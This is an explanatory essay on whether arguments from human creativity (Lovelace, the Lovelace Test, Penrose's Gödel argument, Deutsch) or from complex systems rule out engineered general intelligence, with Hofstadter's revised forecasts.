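# Do human creativity or complex systems rule out engineered general intelligence?

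## What the two objections claim and what "ruling out" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can, including tasks its makers did not build it for. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the early days of computing over whether anyone could engineer one. Many of the doubts concern cost or time. Two others, one based on human creativity and one on the study of complex systems, concern what a mind is.

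The creativity objection is that people come up with things nobody gave them, while a program only carries out what somebody put into it. On this view, a program is like a cook who can only follow the recipe, whereas a person who finds the butter gone might try olive oil and yoghurt and end up with a better cake. Ada Lovelace argued in 1843 that a computing machine cannot originate anything. The physicist David Deutsch thinks a program could be creative, but that nobody can yet define creativity well enough to write one. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman tie creativity to life, and hold that only organisms find new uses for the things around them. In a popular version of the objection, Mind Matters (2020), a site that argues against machine minds, described creativity as something "machines don't really do" and quoted the engineer Robert Marks, who holds that whatever nobody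 can calculate "cannot be uploaded".

The complexity objection is that a mind arises from a huge number of interacting parts, and that nobody can predict what the whole will do from the rules its parts follow. On a busy motorway, a jam can form without an accident or roadworks. Each driver has simple habits, such as keeping a distance and braking when the car in front brakes, yet a person who knew those habits perfectly could not predict from them where the next jam will appear. If minds are like that, an engineer cannot start from the behaviour she wants and reason back to the parts that would produce it. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, concludes that the usual way of designing AI fails. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and conclude that nobody can model the brain or, therefore, build an AGI.

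### The terms

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI, a system for one task or one family of tasks. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, gives the example of chess programs, which cannot see or solve algebra problems, and adds that a program that solves algebra problems cannot play chess. An AGI would be a single system that did most or all of these jobs in a coordinated way.

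A task is computable if a digital computer could do it by following a step-by-step procedure. Long division is computable, since a child with enough paper can do it by rote. Rapaport, who works in AI, sees the field's aim as finding out how much of cognition (reasoning, perception, learning, understanding language) is computable.

A complex system has many parts whose nonlinear interactions produce behaviour that is hard or impossible to derive from the rules of the parts. "Nonlinear" means that effects are out of proportion to causes. Adding ten cars to an empty road changes nothing, but adding ten to a crowded one may bring traffic to a halt. An ant colony is a complex system. Each ant lays and follows scent without a map, yet the colony settles on a short path to the food. Landgrebe and Smith use the term more strictly. As Rapaport points out, they make it true almost by definition that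 nobody can predict a complex system well enough for engineering.

People making these arguments often confuse two kinds of unpredictability. One is chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow until exact forecasts fail. A pocket calculator is enough to produce it. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), starting from 0.2, gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289, and so on without settling down. If the starting number is 0.200001 instead, the gap between the two sequences roughly doubles at each step, on average, so after about twenty steps they are unrelated. A forecaster who knows the rule exactly still loses track of the sequence after even a slight error in measuring the starting number.

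Computational irreducibility is Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose outcome can be found only by running it. Here the trouble is not measurement error. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million, nobody has to do a million additions, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer at once. Compare a pattern that Wolfram made well known, Rule 30. Start with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle, and work out each new row from the one above. Where a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell below it is black if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Where the left neighbour is black, the cell below is black only if the other two are both white. The starting row is known exactly, and yet nobody has found a real shortcut to the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row. (Nobody has proved that there is none, either.)

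Both examples are computable, and a few lines of code can run either one. "Chaotic" and "irreducible" describe how hard a process is to forecast, not whether a computer can carry it out.

The last pair of terms is simulation and emulation, which writers use loosely. Rapaport defines them by treating a behaviour as a function f, a rule that takes inputs to outputs. One agent simulates another's f-behaviour if it also computes f, by any method. It emulates that behaviour if it computes f in the same way, with the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. Suppose one pupil finds 47 × 6 by long multiplication and another adds up six 47s. The second has simulated the first. A third pupil who follows the same long multiplication line by line has emulated the first. Rapaport sees a spectrum between simulation and emulation, and people disagree about where on it an AGI would have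 to be.

### Four ways to build a mind

Most people picture engineers designing a mind from a specification, which means stating what the system must do and deriving its mechanisms from that statement. Pocket calculators are designed this way, and so were older chess programs, whose programmers decided themselves how much a knight was worth.

The builders set up a general-purpose structure with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly nudges those numbers towards values that do better on the data or earn more reward. Nobody writes the resulting mechanisms by hand. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by guessing the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Robert Wright writes in an extract from his book *The God Test*, published in Fortune (2026), that these models begin training with nothing like a dictionary and are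 never given one. He quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, said that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge "but it wasn't put in by people".

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives another example. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the 1979 book by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, expected self-reference to be the secret of machine intelligence. Aaronson observes that nobody had to build self-reference into the models of 2026, apart from instructions telling a model what its role is. The models discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people do. He says this ability was a by-product of training.

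Artificial evolution works on a population of candidate designs. An engineer who wants a better radio antenna might have a program generate a thousand bent-wire shapes, score each for reception, discard the worst, copy the rest with random changes, and repeat the process a few hundred times. The engineer has to supply the scoring method but doesn't need a theory of why the winning shape works.

The remaining way is to copy a brain by scanning one in enough detail to reproduce its workings in some other material, most likely software. The brain's scale makes this very difficult. The science journalist John Horgan wrote in Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that a healthy adult brain has about 100 billion neurons. One neuron can link to as many as 100,000 others, and the links keep forming, strengthening, weakening and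 dissolving. In the same report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi named copying the mammalian brain and evolving a machine as two strategies for building a conscious machine, but did not mention writing a specification.

An objection to one of these routes may not apply to the others. Nobody can write a specification for creativity without defining it, but copying a brain requires no such definition. Even if brains can't be copied, somebody might still design a mind that works differently. Forecasters have long treated the routes separately. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson expected computers as capable as the brain within a century or so if people managed to emulate brains, and in two to four centuries if they did not.

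Some objections would rule out more. If thinking is not computable at all, then no program can think, whether it came from a programmer, a training run, an evolving population or a brain scan. Engineered general intelligence would then require a machine that is not a digital computer.

### Four strengths of "cannot"

"Engineers cannot build a mind" might mean that the idea contradicts logic or mathematics. The standard example of such an impossibility is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose a program H could always tell correctly whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. One could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D runs forever if H predicts stopping, and stops if H predicts running forever. When D is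 given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist, however fast the computer. The theorem rules out only a single method that works for every program, and people can easily tell whether many particular programs stop.

The machine might instead contradict physics. A perpetual motion machine, which would give out more energy than it takes in, is logically possible but would violate the conservation of energy. The physicist Roger Penrose has made an argument about minds that is partly of this kind. As Aaronson summarises it, human brains have access to exotic physics, and through it to something about self-reference that no program can capture. Aaronson thinks this is wrong, and says most experts agree with him.

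A weaker claim is that the task is beyond known methods. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from their product would take an ordinary computer longer than anybody could wait, even with the best published methods. Still, nobody has proved that a fast method does not exist. It is easy to mistake this sort of "cannot" for a stronger one, and Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith do so. They claim a mathematical impossibility, but he thinks they have shown only a practical one that holds for current mathematical techniques.

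The weakest claim is only that engineered general intelligence is far off, like a crewed landing on a moon of Saturn. An example is the subtitle of *The Consciousness Conundrum*, Horgan's essay in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report, which describes the brain's "wetware" as far too complex to replicate in a computer "anytime soon".

Only the claims about logic and physics strictly rule anything out. The four claims also fail in different ways. To refute a claim based on a theorem, a critic has to find a mistake in the proof or show that the theorem does not apply to the case. A claim about known methods no longer holds once somebody finds a new method. A claim about distance can turn out wrong simply because progress is faster than expected.

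### Hofstadter's remark and its revision

The last of these happened to Hofstadter. The 2008 report collected views from well-known technologists and scientists on the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence and begin improving themselves. Hofstadter said it might happen someday, but that "life and intelligence are far more complex than the current singularitarians seem to believe". He doubted it would come in the next couple of centuries.

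People have quoted the remark ever since as a statement of AGI scepticism. The entry on AGI scepticism at LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI, uses it to introduce the view that AGI is possible in principle but not near. An older version of the entry, on the Alignment Forum, added that even exponential growth in computing power does not help anyone understand how to build an AGI. That addition makes the objection about missing methods as well as how far off AGI is, so an appeal to complexity does not by itself establish how strong a claim of impossibility is being made.

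Hofstadter had wanted the goal to be distant. Rough Type's blog post *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him as saying that he would have been "extremely upset" if the field had come close to human intelligence within about thirty years, because it would have made him fear that human minds were not deep. In Quartz's *Q&A* (2017), he still did not regard the AI of the day as intelligent at all.

By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind, as he explained that year in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview by Amy Jo Kim. Around 1960 he had known computers as rigid things that a single typing error could defeat. He saw no reason why they could not rival people in principle, but he thought it would take hundreds of years to get them to behave fluidly. His view changed after the defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the Go programs, better machine translation, and systems that answered hard questions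 in ordinary language and wrote poetry. When he now said that machines would "soon" eclipse people, part of him meant five years, part of him meant twenty, and part of him had no idea. He also took back some of his reason for the old forecast, saying that the mind was maybe "not so mysterious" or so impenetrably complex as he had imagined when he wrote his books.

Hofstadter still warned, in The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023), that it is a deep mistake to treat programs with no experience of the world outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about it. But his forecast has kept moving earlier. He told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that a singularity was "very possible", and that he had retitled an essay from "Who will be we, in 2493?" to "Who will be we, in 2093?". He was wondering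 whether to change the date again, to 2033.

### Where the main positions stand

Few people who raise these objections use this vocabulary, so deciding which sense of "ruling out" they intend takes some judgement. Lovelace, for example, offered no proof, but she clearly meant more than that a creative machine would be difficult to build.

| Who | What they claim | Way of building at issue | Strength of the "cannot" |
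|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelace | A program cannot originate anything | Design from a specification | A limit of principle, from what a program is; nearest to logic |
| Deutsch | Nobody can program creativity before explaining it | Any attempt without a theory of creativity, design above all | Beyond known methods |
| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman | Only living things find new uses for things | Everything that runs as an algorithm, by whichever way people build it | Contradicts logic or mathematics |
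| Loosemore | Nobody can derive a mind's behaviour from the rules of its parts | Design from a specification | Beyond the usual methods |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Nobody can model the brain well enough | Copying a brain in software, which they regard as the only way | Contradicts mathematics, by their account; beyond known methods, by Rapaport's |
| Hofstadter in 2008 | Minds are far more complex than enthusiasts think | None in particular | Merely far off |

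## The argument that a program cannot originate anything

In 1842 the Italian military engineer Luigi Menabrea published a paper in French on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed. Ada Lovelace translated it the following year and added her own notes. Nobody ever built a full-scale Engine, and her notes are the most comprehensive description of its more advanced capabilities, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

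Note G, the last of Lovelace's *Notes by the Translator*, contains what many people regard as the first computer program. Before presenting it, Lovelace warns readers against exaggerated ideas of what the Engine could do. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. It can follow a mathematical derivation but cannot anticipate a mathematical truth, and it is meant to help people use what they already know.

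Lovelace still thought the Engine's output could be interesting. In Note A she suggested that it might compose elaborate music of any complexity if somebody could express the relations between musical sounds in its notation. She also expected it to help science indirectly, because mathematicians who rearranged their formulas to suit it would see them in a new light. So she apparently thought a machine could produce a fine piece of music without originating it. The originator would presumably be whoever worked out the rules of harmony and put them into the machine.

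The claim that a machine cannot originate anything could mean that it never does anything its makers did not expect, that it never reaches a conclusion beyond what they told it, or that it deserves no credit even for unexpected actions and new conclusions, because its makers are the source of everything it does. Alan Turing addressed all of these, though people mostly remember what he said about surprise.

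### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the Turing test. He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. This refutes the claim that machines never do anything unexpected, but it doesn't show that they originate anything, since a spreadsheet with a typing error can also surprise its author. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls it peculiar that he turned "originate" into "surprise". Turing anticipated part of this objection. He expected critics to say that his surprise came from a creative act of his own, and replied that being surprised by a person or a book requires the same act.

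Turing blamed the objection on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody knows whether White can always force a win. A machine that only works out the consequences of its instructions can therefore produce a result that nobody knew. Its instructions contain its conclusions only in the way that the axioms of geometry contain the theorems, and people still credit mathematicians for proving theorems.

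Turing also proposed a machine that learns. He would build something like a child's mind and educate it, partly by reward and punishment, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the machine. He compared one kind of mind to a piano string, which sounds when struck and then falls silent, and another to an atomic pile above a certain size, in which one neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that keeps growing. He wondered whether a machine could be like the pile.

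A learning machine does things that nobody knew how to order it to do, so Lovelace's description does not fit it. In effect, she was describing design from a specification, while Turing was proposing training. A critic could still credit everything the machine does to its teachers and data, but Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown from what his teachers planted in him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that biology and genetic inheritance limit what a person can do, just as a program limits what a computer can do, and that once the program is complex enough, it is hard to say whether these limits differ in kind. If originating something means doing it without prior causes, people may never originate anything either.

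The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his colleagues called Turing's answer "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They argued that computers surprise people because programmers are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware occasionally fails, and that none of this amounts to originating anything. The encyclopedia replies that people originate something in almost every conversation, by producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that nobody had shown a computer couldn't do the same. Chatbots now do this routinely, but Bringsjord meant something more demanding by origination.

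### The Lovelace Test

Programmers who try to pass the Turing test end up writing programs that trick the judges, and they know perfectly well that they are doing so. This was the complaint of Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They wanted a test that depended on what the makers know rather than on how an audience reacts. An artificial agent A, which a human H designed, passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

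1. A produces some output o, such as a story.
2. A produced o by processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. H, or somebody with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o.

The requirement of an output only gives the judges something to examine. The requirement of repeatability excludes lucky accidents, as when a failing memory chip improves a poem by changing one word. The main requirement is the one about explanation. A conjuror's coin trick would fail it because the conjuror knows how the coin vanished, even if the audience doesn't.

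An ordinary program fails for the same reason. Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a storytelling program, Brutus, while believing that human literary creativity is beyond computation. They had supplied its knowledge of plots and its ways of phrasing things, so they could trace its stories back to their own work. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, mentions the criticism that nothing could ever pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build A could also explain o, given enough time. By this argument, even a learning system would fail, since its makers could work out what data it must have needed to produce o.

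That seems too hasty for today's networks. Developers usually cannot explain why a large language model produced one sentence rather than another, so such a model seems to pass whenever it writes anything. Bringsjord considered this reply in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), a conversation with Robert Marks. He granted that trained networks are black boxes and to that extent meet his condition about explanation, but he answered that the tasks are too easy. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, made a move that went against all convention, but Go is a finite game, and a simple search through the possible moves would play it perfectly given enough time. A self-driving car that keeps to its lane has likewise learned to approximate something simple that people already understand.

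So Bringsjord in effect adds the condition that people must not already have an algorithm for the task. His example of such a task was writing a novel "of the right sort", with checks that nobody had stored the novel or passages of it beforehand. Under this condition, networks that play Go no longer pass trivially. But language models could still pass, because nobody can write down an algorithm for a good novel. Somebody also has to judge whether the novel is good, so the test again relies on an audience, which it was supposed to avoid.

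The test's result also depends on what counts as an explanation, and it has little to do with creativity under either of two definitions. The makers of a network can save all its adjustable numbers, feed in the same text again and follow every multiplication that leads to the output. If that is an explanation, no program will ever pass, and neither would a person whose brain scientists could record in the same detail. If an explanation has to be something a person can grasp, such as "it picked this word to set up a rhyme", then large networks pass constantly, even when they only mislabel a cat as a dog.

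Bringsjord's own standard is higher than the three conditions suggest. Marks proposed that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play draughts without further programming. Bringsjord called that only problem-solving, because the two games have the same formal structure. He thought a better example would be a machine that took something people had built for one purpose and did something completely different with it, like the television hero MacGyver, though even that would be a long way from originating something.

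### Riedl's revision

Riedl dropped the condition about explanation. In his version, a human evaluator picks a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets any requirements she can express in ordinary language. One of his examples is a love story in which aliens carry off the boy and a talking cat helps the girl to save the world. A referee who knows the field rejects requirements that an average person could not meet. The machine succeeds if the evaluator agrees that the result is the chosen type of work and meets her requirements. She can set as many requirements as she likes, which makes it hard for the machine to succeed by copying.

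The test also gives a score. Each evaluator starts with one requirement and adds another every round until the machine fails, and Riedl averages the failing round numbers across evaluators. With three evaluators, a machine that fails in rounds five, nine and four scores six.

These changes make the test usable, though *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field that calls the original test "rather abstract", lists the "massive human intervention" the new one needs as a drawback. Riedl also made the test less demanding in some ways. The work only has to be as good as an unskilled person's, evaluators ignore its beauty, and there is no passing score. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) treats meeting the requirements as well as an average person does as compelling evidence of intelligence, which is what Riedl wanted the test to provide. But a machine could meet them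 while its makers understood every step. In 2014 Riedl wrote that no existing story generator could pass, mostly because such programs needed somebody to describe the story's world in advance. A 2026 chatbot will write the story about the cat in seconds. Bringsjord could accept this and still hold that the people behind the program and its data had originated whatever was in the story.

### The claim that insight is not computable

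A stronger version of the objection holds that creative insight is not computable at all. Unlike a dispute over who deserves the credit, this claim would limit what machines can do. Marks takes this view in his book *Non-Computable You*, whose subtitle refers to what people do that AI "never will". In an extract, *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks (2022) accepts the Lovelace Test as the definition of creativity in software. He writes that programs sometimes surprise him, but that their answers always result from their programming. He told Bringsjord that he applies the test to the AI stories he sees in the news, and that nothing has really passed.

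A record of failures so far cannot establish that no algorithm will ever succeed. Bringsjord's remarks about the novelist Flannery O'Connor have a similar gap. She can make a reader feel what a character feels in two or three sentences, and he said nobody can claim that an algorithm could do this even in theory, "because we don't have the algorithm". The lack of an algorithm is a good reason not to assume that one exists, but it doesn't prove that none does. Nobody had an algorithm for playing Go well in 1990, and one was later found. Rapaport (2022) argues in *Will AI Succeed?* that computability is a logical or mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable. He adds that no such argument has won general acceptance. Rapaport wrote this for one side of a planned debate book, with Bringsjord on the other.

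Roger Penrose thinks he has such an argument, based on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for mechanically deriving theorems from them. It is sound if it proves only truths, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system S that covers enough arithmetic, a sentence G(S) that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in S". A proof of G(S) in S would make G(S) false, so if S is sound, no such proof exists and G(S) is true.

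The philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded in 1961 that minds are not machines. He argued that any machine that produces theorems corresponds to a formal system, so there is a true sentence, called its Gödel sentence, that it can never produce, and that a person can see this sentence is true. Adding the sentence to the machine as a new axiom only makes a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

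Penrose heard about Gödel's theorem in a logic course at Cambridge in the early 1950s, and it turned him against the idea that thinking is computation. In Penrose (1996), a reply to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, he noted that none of them had disputed its conclusion that mathematicians do not find out truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound. Mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot recognise as sound. He tried to rule this out too, with roughly the following argument.

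1. Suppose a formal system F contains every method of proof that human mathematicians could in principle come to trust completely. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. A mathematician who studies F can reason that if she is F, then F is sound, because the methods she trusts completely lead only to truths.
3. If she is F, then adding the true statement "I am F" to the system cannot make it unsound. So the enlarged system, F′, is sound too.
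4. If F′ is sound, then its Gödel sentence G(F′) is true and F′ cannot prove it.
5. She has now worked out that G(F′) is true, using only her own methods and the supposition "I am F".
6. Her own methods plus that supposition are exactly what F′ contains. So F′ can prove G(F′) after all.
7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other. So she is not F, and since the same reasoning works for any other formal system, no program has all her methods.

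Penrose argues that recognizing a Gödel sentence as true takes insight into what the rules mean, and that no set of rules can supply all such insight.

### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that the mathematician knows she is consistent. Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system, which can prove anything, including its own Gödel sentence. Unless she knows that she is consistent, she can say only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and F can prove that too. Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas had published, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*.

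Lucas replied that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and drop a contradiction when they notice it. An inconsistent machine, he argued, would assert both halves of a contradiction, and since everything follows from a contradiction, it might assert anything at all, which people generally do not do. He also pointed out that mathematicians have proved the consistency of arithmetic using methods from outside it, and suggested that people may have to assume their own consistency in order to think at all.

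None of these arguments quite establishes what he needs. A contradiction might lie so deep in a person's beliefs that she never draws any conclusion from it. Proofs from outside a system rely on further methods whose consistency can also be doubted, and it is hard to see how anyone could step outside her own mind to check it. Even if thought requires an assumption, that assumption could still be false.

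People may also have blind spots like the ones Lucas found in machines. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is a truth he cannot consistently assert, although everyone else can see that it is true.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, took Penrose's argument more seriously than most critics did, and found that the contradiction in it comes from a thinker's certainty that she is sound, whether or not her mind is a program. Suppose a thinker is certain that she is sound, and let K be the sentence "I do not believe K". If she believed K, her belief would be false, so she can see that if she is sound, she does not believe K, which makes K true. Since she is certain that she is sound, she concludes that K is true and believes it, which makes K false. Chalmers concludes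 that people may be sound but cannot know it with complete certainty.

Penrose replied by restricting the argument to claims of the form "this computation never stops", which are all it needs. K is not a claim of that form. He described an imaginary thinker who asserts such a claim exactly when it is true, and who also believes that all her assertions are true. No contradiction follows, which does seem to block Chalmers's paradox, but Penrose defined his thinker as non-computable from the start. The example shows that certainty about one's own soundness can be coherent, but it doesn't settle whether human beings are justified in having that certainty.

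Penrose thinks they do, because the point of a proof is to make people believe its conclusion. If mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, he says, science would collapse with it. He regards mathematicians' errors as correctable departures from an ideal that they can recognise. His critics brought up, among other errors, that of the logician Gottlob Frege, who trusted the principles on which he meant to found arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Mathematicians repaired the damage and science carried on, which fits Penrose's view. But the episode also suggests that people can do good mathematics without being infallible about which methods are sound.

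A separate reply is that nobody could recognise F as her own. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that constructing a Gödel sentence requires understanding the system thoroughly, and the system in a human head might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Chalmers adds that the system might be a huge network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than anything that looks like a set of axioms and rules.

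Penrose's response applies directly to trained systems. He accepts that learning and artificial evolution could produce almost unimaginably complex robots, but their builders would know the procedure that produced them. From that procedure, he argues, one could construct a formal system containing everything the robots would ever firmly assert, and the original argument would then apply to that system. He also doubts that natural selection could have produced a hidden algorithm for advanced mathematics, since our remote ancestors had no use for one. But knowing the procedure that produced a system does not establish that the system asserts only truths, and engineers who know how they train their language models still have to check the answers.

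Gödel himself concluded, more cautiously, that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve. The philosopher Koellner notes that Gödel called this either-or statement a "mathematically established fact". Gödel did not claim to have proved which half is true.

### What would follow if the premises were true

If Lovelace was right about the Engine, a machine originates nothing when somebody knew how to order each of its steps. This counts against machines that engineers design from a specification, but not against those produced by training or evolution. If "explain" in Bringsjord's condition includes following every multiplication, then no program originates anything. A program that originates nothing could still write excellent novels, prove new theorems and do most of the other intellectual work that people do,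 which is all that AGI requires, even if the credit went to the people who made it.

Penrose's undisputed conclusion is that mathematicians use no algorithm they could know to be sound. This does not rule out engineering a general intelligence that makes mistakes, or one whose soundness nobody can verify. If people can also be certain of their own soundness, and the rest of his argument works, then human mathematical understanding is not computable, and no program could match all of it, however it was produced.

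Even then, the machine might lack very little. Lucas claimed only that for any given machine the mind is better in one respect, "and therefore different". A program's Gödel sentence would be extremely long and complicated, and a program that could not settle it might still do most of what people do. Penrose expects a future theory of physics to be non-computable, so his argument would not rule out a machine that used the same physics as the brain. Lucas accepted that people might one day build something out of silicon that had a mind of its own.

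The argument from Gödel's theorem applies to creativity in general only if composing and inventing depend on the same non-computable understanding as seeing that a Gödel sentence is true. Penrose thinks understanding is a general quality that natural selection favoured long before anyone did mathematics. But Gödel's theorem is about what formal systems can prove, and nobody has used it to derive anything about writing a novel.

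## The argument that creativity has not been defined well enough to build

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, disagrees with Penrose about the brain. In *Creative blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argued that a creative program is possible, but that somebody has to explain creativity first. In an abridged version on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he wrote that the search for AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He added that Turing would have been as good at programming an AGI as anybody alive in 2012.

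### Why a thinking program must exist

Deutsch bases his case for AGI on the universality of computation, the fact that a single machine can do the work of any other if it has the right program. His example is a washing machine. Half a century ago its electronics could do nothing except run a washing machine. Manufacturers later found it cheaper to put in a general-purpose chip and program it. He went through the argument in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. It goes roughly like this:

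1. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can run any program. An ordinary computer does the same until it breaks down or runs out of memory.
2. A universal quantum computer can perform any computation that any physical object can perform, and a universal Turing machine can compute the same functions, though perhaps far more slowly.
3. A brain is a physical object.
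4. So there is a program that does whatever a brain does, including whatever makes it creative.

The second step depends on physics. The argument would fail if the brain used some process that no computer could reproduce, as Penrose believes it does. Deutsch finds Penrose's view implausible and says most researchers in the quantum theory of computation do too.

The conclusion is only that the program exists. Similarly, for every curable disease, some possible string of letters clearly describes a cure, but knowing this doesn't help a chemist find it. Pinker pointed out that no company would get to AGI just by building a universal Turing machine. Deutsch agreed, and said that we lack the knowledge needed to write the program.

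He thinks the missing knowledge might be small. He argues that people can create explanations and other apes can't, so the information for doing it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. A single idea might be enough, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". But those differences may work only in combination with everything the two species share, so understanding the differences alone might not be enough.

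### What a programmer would have to specify

Deutsch thinks the mark of a mind is its ability to create new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people learn by guessing and then criticising their guesses. This account of learning covers much more than science. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch described an early human watching somebody cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling. She had to guess what each action was for before she could copy the whole procedure.

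Most programs are easier to specify. A temperature converter has to turn a Celsius reading C into 9C/5 + 32, so an input of 100 must give 212, and anyone can check whether it does. Deutsch's essay contrasts this with a program that explains dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity would account for the way galaxies move. A customer could give the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, but none of them would be new, because the customer would already have thought of them.

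This argument does not hold as stated, because a customer can state a test without knowing the answer. For example, a simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof that nobody has seen before. For dark matter, the customer could ask for any hypothesis that fits the astronomers' measurements, but bad explanations can fit them too. One such explanation is that an invisible spirit pushes each galaxy exactly as we observe. Physicists reject it because it would have fitted any other measurements equally well, but nobody has managed to turn all such criticisms into a checklist. Deutsch, again following Popper, says that there is no criterion of truth for explanations, and that people revise their objectives as they search.

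So Deutsch concludes that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality", meaning that there is no fixed test for what counts as a successful output for a given input. Chess programs, by contrast, have a fixed goal, and according to Deutsch, every improvement in them since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to that goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, or invent another game.

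Deutsch's claim must be that nobody could write down an AGI's right outputs, or a test for them, in advance. He can't mean that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs, because he accepts that an AGI could be a deterministic program, which would always produce the same outputs from the same starting state and inputs. If he is right, his claim counts against training as well as design, and he says that the technique of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it "will have to be dropped".

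Pinker asked why a creative machine couldn't have a fixed goal, such as finding a new melody or a new cure, and no other goals. Deutsch replied that if people in 1900 had been asked what knowledge would supply all the electricity wanted in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. A machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. The machine would also have had to choose between steam, solar energy and other paths, which Deutsch thinks requires values that it can change.

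The uranium example is a good reason not to limit in advance what a machine may think about, but a much weaker reason not to fix its final goal. A chemist looking for a malaria drug may change her methods every week, and even take up a branch of biology she had never heard of, without changing her goal. Her employer can test whether the drug works without having foreseen how she would find it.

### His view of language models

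In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a 2025 podcast interview, Deutsch said that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast and were going in a great direction, but that this was "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. He had also said in an earlier talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

In the podcast, Deutsch acknowledged that people also do plenty of uncreative things. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless because the objective is well defined, but a gardener works out what the garden should be while working on it. When the interviewers asked what a first sign of AGI would look like, Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not something in a machine. The theory would explain why any program with a given property would be an AGI. He saw no sign of such a theory and found that frustrating.

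He has apparently not changed his mind since. TCS's small-group discussion series, *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence*, lists him as the speaker on 30 July 2026, discussing the limitations of "the LLM paradigm" (large language models).

### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, replied to Deutsch's essay in 2012. Like Deutsch, he thinks AGI is possible, so he did not dispute universality. He disagreed with Deutsch's inference from the field's slow progress, Deutsch's demand for a philosophical theory, and Deutsch's contrast between explaining and predicting.

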